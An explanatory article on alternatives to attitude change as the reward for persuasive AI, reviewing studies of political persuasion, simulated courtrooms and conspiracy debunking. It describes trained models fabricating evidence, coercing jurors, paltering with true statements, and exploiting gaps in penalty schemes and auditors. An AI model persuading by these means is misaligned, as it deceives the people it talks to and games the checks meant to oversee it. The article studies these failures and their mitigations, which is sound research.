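# Alternatives to attitude change as a training target for persuasive AI

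## What a persuasive AI is trained to do, and what could replace it

A persuasive AI is a language model, or a product built on one, whose developers have trained or instructed it to change what people believe or do. Some negotiate prices or ask for charitable donations. Others try to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and researchers build some to learn how persuasive a machine can be. Training any of them requires a target, which is the quantity the system learns to increase. The usual target is attitude change, measured as the difference between a person's stated agreement with a claim before and after a message. The difference counts as positive when the person moves toward the persuader's position.

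Attitude change is easy to measure, but it doesn't reflect whether the claim is true or what the system said to produce the change. Developers could instead train for accurate beliefs, calibrated probabilities, understanding, beliefs that respond properly to counterargument, or informed approval after the fact. Comparing these targets requires some knowledge of how training by reward works.

### How a reward shapes a language model

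Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large amount of writing. At that stage it can continue text but converses poorly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a large model prompted with the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gave the right name, then continued with text about state governors, an executive order and facts about the calendar.

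Lambert describes the standard remedy as having three steps. First, developers show the model examples of questions with good answers until it answers in that form. Second, they collect human judgments about which of two answers is better and train another model to predict those judgments. Third, the original model produces many answers, the other model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model's internal parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This third step is called reinforcement learning, and the score given to a message or conversation is called the reward. No one explains to the model during this step what makes an answer good.

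The second model, a reward model, predicts the reward a response would earn, so developers don't have to ask a person about each of the many responses generated in training. In the standard version, it gives each response a score *r*, and the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A means about 73%.

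A persuasion reward model predicts how far a reply will move the person reading it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built one from 56,283 conversations in which an AI had argued with people about politics. At each turn, a chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies and sent the one the reward model scored as most persuasive. This procedure filters the chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot itself.

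Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, went further and let the reward alter the persuading model. Their setting was a courtroom game drawn from historical London trials. One model played the prosecutor and another played a juror, who stated a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

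reward = μ₃ − μ₀,

where μ₀ is the juror's belief at the start and μ₃ the belief after the third round. The juror here is a simulated listener, a language model that takes the place of a human one during training. Simulated listeners make thousands of practice conversations affordable. They also mean that the system learns what moves a model, which may or may not move a person.

### How attitude change becomes a number

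Researchers measure attitude change in human listeners by giving them the same short survey twice. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each of 76,977 UK adults a political issue and asked three questions about it, each answered on a scale from 0 to 100. Most participants then had a conversation of two to ten turns with an AI instructed to argue for one side, and answered the same questions afterwards. A person whose answers averaged 40 before the conversation and 52 after it has moved 12 points.

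For their main results, the researchers compared the average final answer of people who had talked to the persuader with that of a control group who had not, rather than using that individual difference. Answers also drift without persuasion, because people think the question over or mark the scale a little differently the second time. A control group removes this drift from an average, but a reward has to be based on a single conversation, where the drift remains. Individual rewards are therefore noisier than the published effects might suggest.

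The answers are also only self-reports. According to *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), repeatedly asking people for the same number during a dialogue can itself change their behavior and may encourage them to keep their answers consistent. Asking people directly about change can lead to response substitution, in which they answer a related question instead, such as whether they like the position.

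### A resident and a congestion charge

Suppose a city proposes to charge drivers for entering its center at busy hours, and a resident discusses the plan with an AI. They consider the factual question of whether the charge will cut traffic by at least 10%. The resident has no idea, so starts by putting the probability at 50%. The available evidence supports 70%.

If the system is rewarded for attitude change toward "yes", it earns 20 points for moving the resident from 50% to 70% and 45 points for moving the resident from 50% to 95%, even though 95% is further than 50% from what the evidence supports. An operator who opposed the charge could use the same training to reward change toward "no", and the system would then earn 40 points for talking the resident down to 10%.

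The other question, whether the city should adopt the charge, is one of value. A survey can also put answers to this question on a scale from 0 to 100, and attitude change can be calculated just as easily. But the number now expresses support, not probability, and nothing corresponds to the 70%. Two residents who agree about the traffic forecast may still disagree about the charge because one cares more about quiet streets and the other about the cost of driving to work.

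### Why optimizing a measure separates it from its purpose

In ordinary conversation, attitude change and good reasons go together to some extent, so the number of points someone's attitude moves may look like a fair sign of good argument. It becomes a less reliable sign when training searches for the conversations that move attitudes the most. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Lambert gives in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

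*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism in terms of a true objective, r*, which is what the developers want but cannot observe, and a proxy reward, r̃, which they can compute. Early in training the two rise together. Strong optimization then pushes the model toward outputs that were rare in the data the developers used to build the proxy, where the proxy is least reliable. The proxy also gives the same score to behaviors that differ in ways the developers care about, and the model drifts toward whichever is easiest to produce. For example, the model earns the same reward for moving a resident 20 points with a real traffic study as with an invented one, so if inventing studies is easier than finding them, training favors inventing them.

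Gaming means raising the measured target in ways that do not serve what the target was meant to capture. A system can do this without intending to, because selection by reward is enough to produce it.

Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. A model that games its reward gets better at what is measured, even on new examples, but the training measured the wrong thing. Typically, the reward keeps climbing while the quality of the answers improves for a time and then declines. In one of Lambert's cases, an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it praised a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert traces such behavior to preference data that can give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate.

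Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the model moves away from its starting point. This limits how far the search for higher reward can go. Lambert still considers over-optimization unavoidable wherever the reward comes from a learned model.

Measured attitude change can be a poor training target for persuasive AI in at least three ways. A reward model or simulated listener may misjudge how people react, and more human data would help with this. People may also report a number that they do not quite believe, and better survey questions would help with that. Finally, people may sincerely change their minds for the worse. Neither remedy addresses this third problem, which is the reason to consider a different target.

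### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behavior. Rational persuasion is open about its goals and relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, so it succeeds only if the case survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or degrades the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a type of manipulation.

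These are working definitions. An AI is persuading rationally if it shows the resident traffic counts from cities with similar charges, including disappointing counts, and manipulating if it falsely tells the resident that all the neighbors have already changed their minds. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation slightly differently, as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, and notes that researchers disagree about how to tell it from legitimate influence in practice. Many cases fall near the boundary, such as a moving but true story about one asthmatic child.

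Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, which on their account is present in all manipulation, successful or not. Outcome harm depends on whether the person's beliefs or behavior change in a way that goes against their interests. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, they counted manipulative cues in the AI's messages and separately measured changes in belief and behavior. The frequency of these cues did not consistently predict how much people changed. A developer therefore cannot infer from attitude change alone how much manipulation produced it.

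A further, process-based objection is that influence can be wrong because of how its methods were selected in training, whatever belief results. A system that has tried thousands of approaches and kept the ones that scored well uses an argument because it works. The objection applies even if every sentence is true and the resident finishes at exactly 70%.

### Five replacements and three questions

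Each of the five alternatives puts a different quantity in the place of points moved.

- Belief accuracy rewards the system for bringing the listener's belief closer to the established answer, so that taking the resident from 50% to 70% earns something and going on to 95% loses it again.
- Calibration rewards a match between the probabilities that listeners end up with and how often things turn out that way: of all the claims they hold at 70%, about 70% should prove true.
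- Understanding rewards what listeners can do with what they learned, for example whether the resident can work out how a charge would affect a city with no railway.
- Response to counterargument rewards beliefs that hold up against weak objections and give way to strong ones.
- Reflective endorsement rewards the listener's later approval of how the system changed their mind, given with knowledge of what it did.

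Three questions apply to every one of them: can it be measured, can it be gamed, and does it meet the process-based worry?

Attitude change is much easier to measure than the alternatives, since two short surveys a few minutes apart are enough. For the alternatives, somebody has to establish the 70%, or write and grade a test of understanding. The city will not know whether traffic fell by 10% until the charge has been running for a while, and a person needs time after the conversation to give considered approval. Because of the delay and expense, developers are tempted to use a reward model instead, which brings back the problems of a learned proxy.

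A model can still game a worthier training target. Bengio and colleagues review attempts to train models to produce true statements, and observe that these require someone to define truth and can reward deception that is harder to detect. Training for people's autonomy or well-being is difficult because what people want in the moment can differ from what they say they want after reflection.

Even a target that is easy to measure and hard to game could fail to address the process-based worry, because the system could still choose its words by their effect on the score.

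The answers can also differ between the resident's two questions. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* studied largely subjective propositions. Whether the city should adopt the charge is also subjective, so a grader has no correct answer to use in scoring belief accuracy or calibration. A grader can still check whether the resident understands the main arguments on each side, or ask a month later whether the resident is content with how the conversation went.

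## What happens when attitude change is the reward

All five replacements cost more to measure than attitude change does, so a developer has reason to ask how much damage the usual reward causes before paying for another. Two studies address this question. Hackenburg and colleagues used human listeners and optimized the chatbot mildly, with a reward model picking its replies. Wei and colleagues used a simulated listener and let the reward change the persuader itself. Persuasion rose and accuracy fell in both studies, but their results suggest different answers about whether the false claims contributed to the persuasion.

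### Picking the most persuasive of twelve replies

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. (The 76,977 participants amount to 42,357 separate people, because some joined more than one experiment.)

To build the reward model, the researchers cut each recorded conversation into fragments, one ending after the first turn, one after the second, and so on. They then trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from a fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. This model only chose among the chatbot's own drafts, 12 at a time or 20 in the third experiment, so participants read only messages the chatbot could have written without it.

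On two open-weight models, this selection added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 points on the 100-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts resemble one another, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

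A gain of 2.3 points is modest for any one person, but it is nearly a third of the original effect. The researchers regard it as a lower bound for two reasons. Choosing among a dozen drafts is a weak kind of optimization, and all the drafts in a conversation followed the same instructions about rhetorical strategy, so the reward model could never pick a storytelling reply over a factual one.

### More claims, fewer of them accurate

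Those instructions varied at random between conversations. Some were to tell stories, others to appeal to the participant's moral values or to listen before arguing. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a chatbot told only to be as persuasive as it could.

The researchers therefore counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models. The correlation between density and persuasion across instructions is 0.77, but its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, with only eight sets of instructions to compare.

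Density probably explains only part of the reward model's 2.3-point gain. On the open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, so the reward model seems to have selected for other features of the replies as well.

If people change their minds because they hear more facts, attitude change might look like a reasonable reward after all. That depends on the facts. The researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations, and had a version of it with web search score each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Counting any claim above 50 as accurate, 81% of all claims passed. The share fell in most of the conditions where persuasion rose:

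| Comparison | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open models: reward model chooses replies, against no reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models: further training to imitate persuasive conversations, against none | +0.3 (not statistically significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o: March 2025 version, against August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
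| Most persuasive combination of methods, against the average condition | +6.5 | −14.0 |

Only the first row isolates a persuasion reward, and its fall in accuracy is small. The GPT-4o row compares two rounds of OpenAI's own general training, so rewarding attitude change can't explain its result. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made them more accurate but not reliably more persuasive, which suggests that exposure to persuasive examples didn't lower accuracy.

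The instruction to use facts reduced accuracy more, cutting the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the share fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the chatbot made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. A resident who heard 22 claims about a congestion charge would have little chance of checking them before answering the survey.

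Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the inaccurate claims did not help to persuade. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness did not increase. The number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion across conditions after controlling for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy may therefore be a byproduct of making many claims, since a chatbot pushed to keep adding facts may run out of reliable ones. But an increase of 2.5 percentage points is small, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

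### A courtroom with a fixed list of evidence

Deciding whether a claim in a political conversation is false takes a fact-checker. Wei and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by using 1,221 criminal cases heard between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case comes with a summary and a fixed list of evidence that only the prosecutor can see. If the prosecutor mentions a witness, object, document, date or number that appears in neither, it counts as a fabrication.

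The main persuaders were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. A larger model from the same family played the juror, who was either neutral, starting with a 50% belief in the defendant's guilt, or stubborn, starting at 10% with instructions to discount weak or merely rhetorical arguments. Training used 1,121 of the cases and left 100 for testing. The reward did not depend on whether the defendant was guilty.

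After 100 rounds of training, Qwen3-4B's average belief shift with the stubborn juror had risen from 0.49 to 0.86. The juror started at 0.10, so the largest possible shift was 0.90. On average, the prosecutor left the juror about 59% sure of guilt before training and 96% sure after it. Qwen3-8B's average shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86. Fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six.

In one case, two men stood accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor began with mostly real evidence, including a constable's discovery of the clothes under a bed, and the juror's belief in their guilt rose from 10% to 45%. The juror explained that the case still lacked an eyewitness or a confession, which in effect told the prosecutor what to invent. In the next round, the prosecutor produced two pieces of evidence that were not on the list. One was a note in a defendant's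 handwriting that read "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." The other was surveillance video from a public house, decades before such video could have existed.

The models fabricated more often when trained against a juror who was harder to persuade. They did so in 73% of cases with the neutral juror and in nearly all cases with the stubborn one. The fabrication also spread to tasks outside the training, in which the same models played a seller arranging a house viewing and a nutritionist giving advice.

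To see what the reward favored, Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 conversations for 42 persuasion tactics and adjusted for the difficulty of each case. The tactics most strongly associated with a high final belief included false information, distortion of real evidence and "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what probability or verdict to reach. They also included some honest tactics, such as logical argument, and the reward does not distinguish between the two kinds.

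False claims do seem to persuade in this setting. The juror's instructions may explain much of the difference from the human experiments. The juror couldn't see the list and had been told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true", so an invented confession counted as much as a real one. People arguing with a chatbot about politics have no such assurance. The experiment is better evidence that training will find a weakness in a listener than that human listeners have this one.

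### Why instructions, examples and detection did not hold

The prosecutor's standard instructions already included the sentence "Be honest about what you present." Wei and colleagues tried a much fuller version, which defined 31 permitted tactics and 11 forbidden ones. Before any training on belief shift, this reduced the number of forbidden tactics per case by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B. Training then eroded the improvement. In one case, the model's written reasoning promised to avoid false claims, and its argument went on to quote a threatening letter that did not exist, adding that someone had verified it against estate records. (Telling a persuader to use only true statements, without then training it on attitude change, is a different case and belongs with rewards for accuracy.)

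Before rewarding belief shift, the researchers trained each model to imitate 614 demonstration conversations that contained no forbidden tactics. When a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote the demonstrations, forbidden tactics fell by 45.1% for Qwen3-4B and 16.4% for Qwen3-8B. The use of these tactics rose again once the models were rewarded for belief shift, although models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still used them somewhat less than the others at the same stage.

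Both methods affect where training starts, but the reward still determines which behavior training strengthens. If a model can gain another 0.30 of belief by inventing a letter, an instruction not to invent letters doesn't change its score.

Improving detection addresses a different possibility, that the model does not know it is fabricating. There is some evidence that part of the fabrication was closer to confusion than to lying. When the researchers asked the models whether claims they had invented were accurate facts about the case, the more heavily trained versions accepted more of the same claims as true. The models also made more errors when asked in the middle of the prosecutor's role than when asked the question on its own.

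A second training objective rewarded the model for telling real evidence from invented evidence. The model learned to do this almost perfectly, but its use of forbidden tactics hardly changed. Penalizing those tactics led models to use fewer of them but didn't make them much better at spotting fabrications. A model can recognize an invented exhibit and still present it, because recognizing it earns no reward in the courtroom.

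### What a penalty buys and what it costs

The penalty changes the reward itself. After each practice case, an auditing model checked the prosecutor's arguments for the 11 forbidden tactics and subtracted 0.3 for each kind it found. Leaving aside the small bonus for correct formatting,

reward = μ₃ − μ₀ − 0.3 × n,

where *n* is the number of different forbidden tactics in the conversation. Suppose a prosecutor could achieve a shift of 0.50 honestly and 0.86 with forged evidence:

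| Conversation | Belief shift | Kinds of forbidden tactic | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real evidence only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One invented exhibit | 0.86 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Six invented exhibits | 0.86 | 1 | 0.56 |
| One invented exhibit, and telling the juror what to believe | 0.86 | 2 | 0.26 |

One violation still raises the reward, because it adds 0.36 to the shift and incurs a penalty of 0.30. Since the penalty applies to each kind of tactic and not to each use, forging more exhibits after the first adds no further penalty. Using a second kind of tactic never raises the reward in this example, because even the maximum shift of 0.90 would leave a reward of only 0.30.

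The results fit this pattern. After 200 rounds of training with the penalty and the full instructions, forbidden tactics fell by 56.7% for Qwen3-4B and 55.3% for Qwen3-8B. Most of the reduction came from coercive tactics, such as dictating a verdict. Distortive tactics, such as fabrication, were harder to remove. One possible reason is that a prosecutor who has already forged a confession gains little by also ordering the juror to convict.

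With the penalty, belief shift improved by only 27.3% and 26.0% for the two models, compared with roughly 76% and 132% without it. The comparison is approximate because the earlier runs without a penalty used simpler instructions. Some of the missing persuasion is no loss, since it would have come from invented evidence. But the researchers also take the small gains as a sign that the models had explored few effective legitimate tactics. Adding the GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations brought the improvement in belief shift to 31.0% and 48.5%, and the reduction in forbidden tactics to 72.1% and 60.5%.

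With this combination, the prosecutor argued the stolen bag case very differently. It relied on the constable's testimony, the locked room and the defendants' denials, and used no forged note. The juror's belief in the defendants' guilt reached 35% after the first round and 82% after the second, which was enough to convict.

A developer could raise the penalty. In the example, any penalty above 0.36 would reverse the result, and one above 0.90 would outweigh any reward a detected violation could gain with this stubborn juror. But a higher penalty would also make an auditor's mistakes matter more, since one false flag would cancel all the reward for an honest argument. A gate would go further by withholding all reward from any conversation that failed the check, however persuasive it was.

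Both methods depend on the auditor. Wei and colleagues had people review its verdicts on 30 conversations, and the reviewers agreed with it 95% of the time, though being able to see the verdicts may have raised that figure. The auditor and the juror were also the same underlying model, so the auditor could miss the same tricks that the juror rewarded.

A penalty also covers only the tactics on its list. The 31 permitted tactics include time pressure, creating a sense of scarcity, and priming, which the list describes as "subtle, often unconscious". Some of these would count as manipulation under Akbulut and colleagues' definition when they bypass a person's reasoning. The prosecutor may also omit, without penalty, all evidence that favors the defendant. Developers who rely on penalties have to foresee the ways a system might mislead people, but training can find and reinforce ones they missed.

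### Simulated jurors and small models

The rise from one fabrication to more than six was observed only in experiments where small models persuaded other models. Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 but did not train anything larger. A more capable persuader might find better honest arguments, or produce fabrications that are harder to notice. The effects of the safeguards looked similar when DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another developer, replaced the original juror.

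Two simulated jurors can agree with each other and still be poor stand-ins for a person. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments about which arguments would change someone's mind with which arguments had done so. Every model agreed only slightly with the human results. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A juror with those tendencies might well overvalue a forged document or an imaginary expert, and training would then produce more such fabrications than a human audience would reward.

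Models can also be too easy to persuade. Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues report in *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (August 2026) that persuaders trained by reinforcement learning can talk other models out of correct answers. Success rates depend heavily on the setup. One method of persuasion succeeded in 37% of conversations on *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a benchmark with simulated listeners, and in 89% to 100% on three other benchmarks. The same model played the listener each time, but the listener's design, the scenarios and the rules differed. A belief shift of 0.86 is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the listener.

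Researchers are nevertheless finding ways to make belief change a more effective reward. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that probes a simulated listener's belief during the conversation and rewards the persuader at each step, which gives the system more precise information about which messages work. The method clearly outperformed training on the final outcome alone, and the gains carried over to listener models not used in training.

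## Rewarding movement toward the truth

A developer who already records a listener's belief before and after a conversation needs one more thing to reward accuracy, which is the correct answer. The developer picks a claim with an established answer and sets *t* at 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The reward is the reduction in the listener's error,

reward = |b₀ − t| − |b₁ − t|,

where b₀ is the belief before the conversation, b₁ is the belief after it, and the bars mean the size of the difference regardless of its sign.

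Suppose the resident is 80% sure that a neighboring city scrapped its congestion charge within a year, when the city actually kept it. A system that lowers this belief to 30% gets a reward of 0.50. A system that raises it to 90% gets -0.10, and one that avoids the subject gets zero. The formula doesn't include the operator's view of congestion charges, so a supporter and an opponent of the charge would train the same system.

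### A seller rewarded for an accurate buyer

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a reward of this kind. The model played a seller trying to get a buyer to visit a house. It had a private list of facts about five features, such as the house's size and whether it had a garage. Another model estimated what the buyer believed about each feature. The researchers added up the buyer's errors at the end of the conversation, subtracted the errors at the start, and divided by the number of messages the seller had sent. They call the result belief misalignment, and training rewarded the seller for keeping it low.

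On a normalized scale from 0 to 1, the trained seller averaged 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-following version of the model. A larger Llama model that the researchers simply told to be truthful averaged 0.75.

Improving accuracy lowered the seller's score on its own task from 0.53 to 0.40. The researchers don't consider this a significant sacrifice, and scores varied widely between conversations, but the drop is about a quarter of the original score. Training the model to imitate a filtered set of conversations instead gave a task score of 0.52 and misalignment of 0.25.

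Twenty people also rated the deceptiveness of 60 conversations from this task and three others. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and at 0.61 with a count of false statements. One likely reason for the difference is that a seller can mislead a buyer without saying anything false, for instance by praising the kitchen whenever the garage comes up.

The buyer in this experiment was a language model with no reason to suspect deception, so the seller could correct most of its errors just by stating the facts. Because the formula divides by the number of messages, a seller who had misled the buyer could also reduce the recorded damage by sending more messages. Using the total change in error would close this small loophole.

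### Why the simplest formula rewards false certainty

Whether a house has a garage is certain, but the resident's forecast is not. Suppose a developer trains on many forecasts for which the evidence supports 70%, waits for the outcomes, and then pays the reward. About 70% of the claims turn out true. A listener with belief *b* has an error of 1 − b when the claim proves true and an error of *b* when it proves false, so the expected error is

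0.7 × (1 − b) + 0.3 × b = 0.7 − 0.4b.

This is a straight line that falls all the way to b = 1:

| Listener's final belief | Error if the claim is true | Error if the claim is false | Expected error | Expected reward, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The system receives two and a half times as much reward for making the resident certain as for bringing the resident to the probability that the evidence supports. Certainty also brings the most reward at any other probability except exactly 50%. If the evidence supported only 51%, the reward would still be highest for a belief of 100%.

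Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, tested how this kind of payment affects human forecasters. They paid 48 Princeton students to predict the next moves of players in a recorded game. A third of the students earned an amount proportional to the probability they had given to the move that followed, which is equivalent to paying for low absolute error. The rest were paid under rules that made honest forecasts the most profitable. Students on the absolute-error rule gave forecasts closer to 0% and 100% than the others did, and those forecasts were poorly calibrated. These students had to work out for themselves that exaggerating was profitable, whereas a persuasive AI trained on the same rule by reinforcement learning would discover through trial and error that it gets more reward by making its listener's beliefs too extreme.

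The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes another flaw that appears when the claims are rival answers to one question. Suppose traffic has fallen, and the main cause must be the charge, a new rail line or a recession. A resident who gives each explanation a probability of one-third has an error of 2/3 on the true one and 1/3 on each of the others, or 4/3 in total. A resident who gives all three a probability of zero has a total error of only 1. The system would therefore receive a reward of 1/3 for persuading the resident to reject every explanation, although one of them must be right.

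Developers can avoid both problems with a proper scoring rule, a formula for grading probabilities that gives the true probability the best expected score. Alternatively, they can keep absolute error and train only on single claims whose answers are practically certain, where pushing the listener to 100% does little harm. Or they can set *t* at 0.70 instead of 1 or 0. The system then earns 0.20 for moving the resident from 50% to 70% and loses 0.05 for moving them from 50% to 95%. But estimating the 0.70 is harder than recording what happened.

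### Whether listeners favor the truth on their own

A reward for accuracy would matter less if people were harder to persuade of false things. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and Study 2 used the standard version. In both studies, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence. In Study 3, they instead told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

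| Persuader | Change in belief when promoting the theory (points) | False claims when promoting | Change in belief when debunking (points) | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Study 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Study 3: GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

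The two effects in Study 1 do not differ significantly. A reward for attitude change would have paid both persuaders about equally. With the theories labeled false, a reward for error reduction would have paid the debunker about 0.12 per conversation and charged the promoter about 0.14. (It would also have paid the debunker for correct beliefs that rested partly on false statements.)

Debunking did produce more large shifts, moving 16% of participants in Study 1 by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. It also had far more effect on what people would say in public. In Study 4, participants wrote mock social media posts about their theory before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share who would post in favor of the theory by 23.9 percentage points, while the most effective promoter raised it by 8.8. A developer who measured public statements rather than private belief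 would therefore underestimate the damage a misleading persuader does.

Participants gave little sign of noticing when the AI misled them. In Study 1, they rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale), its information as newer to them, and the AI itself as more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to it. Ratings in Study 2 were similar. However, a pooled analysis of all four studies found slightly higher overall ratings for debunking, so the preference may not hold for every model. Either way, a listener's rating straight after the conversation is a poor substitute for checking their belief against the correct answer.

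The false beliefs were easy to reverse. After the conversations promoting them, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI conversation rebutted the first AI's claims one by one. In Study 1, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. But the correction came within minutes and was made with full knowledge of what the first AI had said, while a person misled by a commercial chatbot may never receive a correction.

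### Accurate statements that mislead

The instruction to use only accurate claims reduced the effect of promoting the theory by roughly two-thirds and left the effect of debunking almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the 14.8% of promoting conversations in which the model did not try to argue for the theory, often because it began laying out accurate information and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The studies recruited their participants separately, so comparisons between them are less secure than comparisons within each one.

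When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the one standard GPT-4o had achieved with permission to lie. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, or misleading someone with statements that are each true. An AI can palter by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or pairing two true statements that together imply something false. For example, it could correctly tell the resident that a shop closed in the month after a neighboring city introduced its charge, but leave out that the owner had announced the closure a year earlier. In Studies 1 and 2, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by more than 10 points.

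A rule about statements would allow many of these conversations, but a reward for error reduction would penalize them because it depends on what the listener ends up believing. This is the main argument for including accuracy in the reward and not only in the instructions. The courtroom experiments also support doing so, since Wei and colleagues found that training on belief shift weakened the effect of an instruction to be honest. GPT-4o had no such training in Study 3, so its good behavior there is weak evidence of how long it would keep following the instruction under a reward for attitude change.

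Some developers' ordinary training already has a similar effect. Study 4 tested four newer models with their standard safeguards. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude and more than 80% for the other two. Claude had the largest effect of the four even though fewer than half of its claims were false, which suggests that a skilled promoter doesn't need to lie most of the time.

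### Informing as an alternative to persuading

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) gives some reason to think that rewarding a system for accuracy would not make it less persuasive when the truth is on its side. Participants already believed a conspiracy theory, rating their belief at about 82 out of 100 on average. An AI instructed to persuade them out of it lowered belief by 10.9 points, and an AI instructed to inform them, while still supplying relevant facts and counterarguments, lowered it by 11.6. An AI instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument lowered it by only 3.8.

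The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the whole effect, so informing might still be somewhat weaker than persuading. Participants who were warned that the AI would try to change their minds also moved by 9.1 points, not detectably less than the rest. In a second experiment, a single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation. Using single messages could make training less expensive, because they are cheaper to generate and test than conversations.

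All of these people started with mostly false beliefs, so informing them and persuading them would change their beliefs in the same direction. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, used a more balanced test. Across several experiments, 2,858 people in Britain rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a control.

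In the main experiment, some participants did their research with a chatbot and others with a search engine. Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less. The changes were small, about 0.1 to 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and almost exactly the same in both groups. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found much the same in the United States. People who used ChatGPT to research crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people without outside help and about as much as people who used Google.

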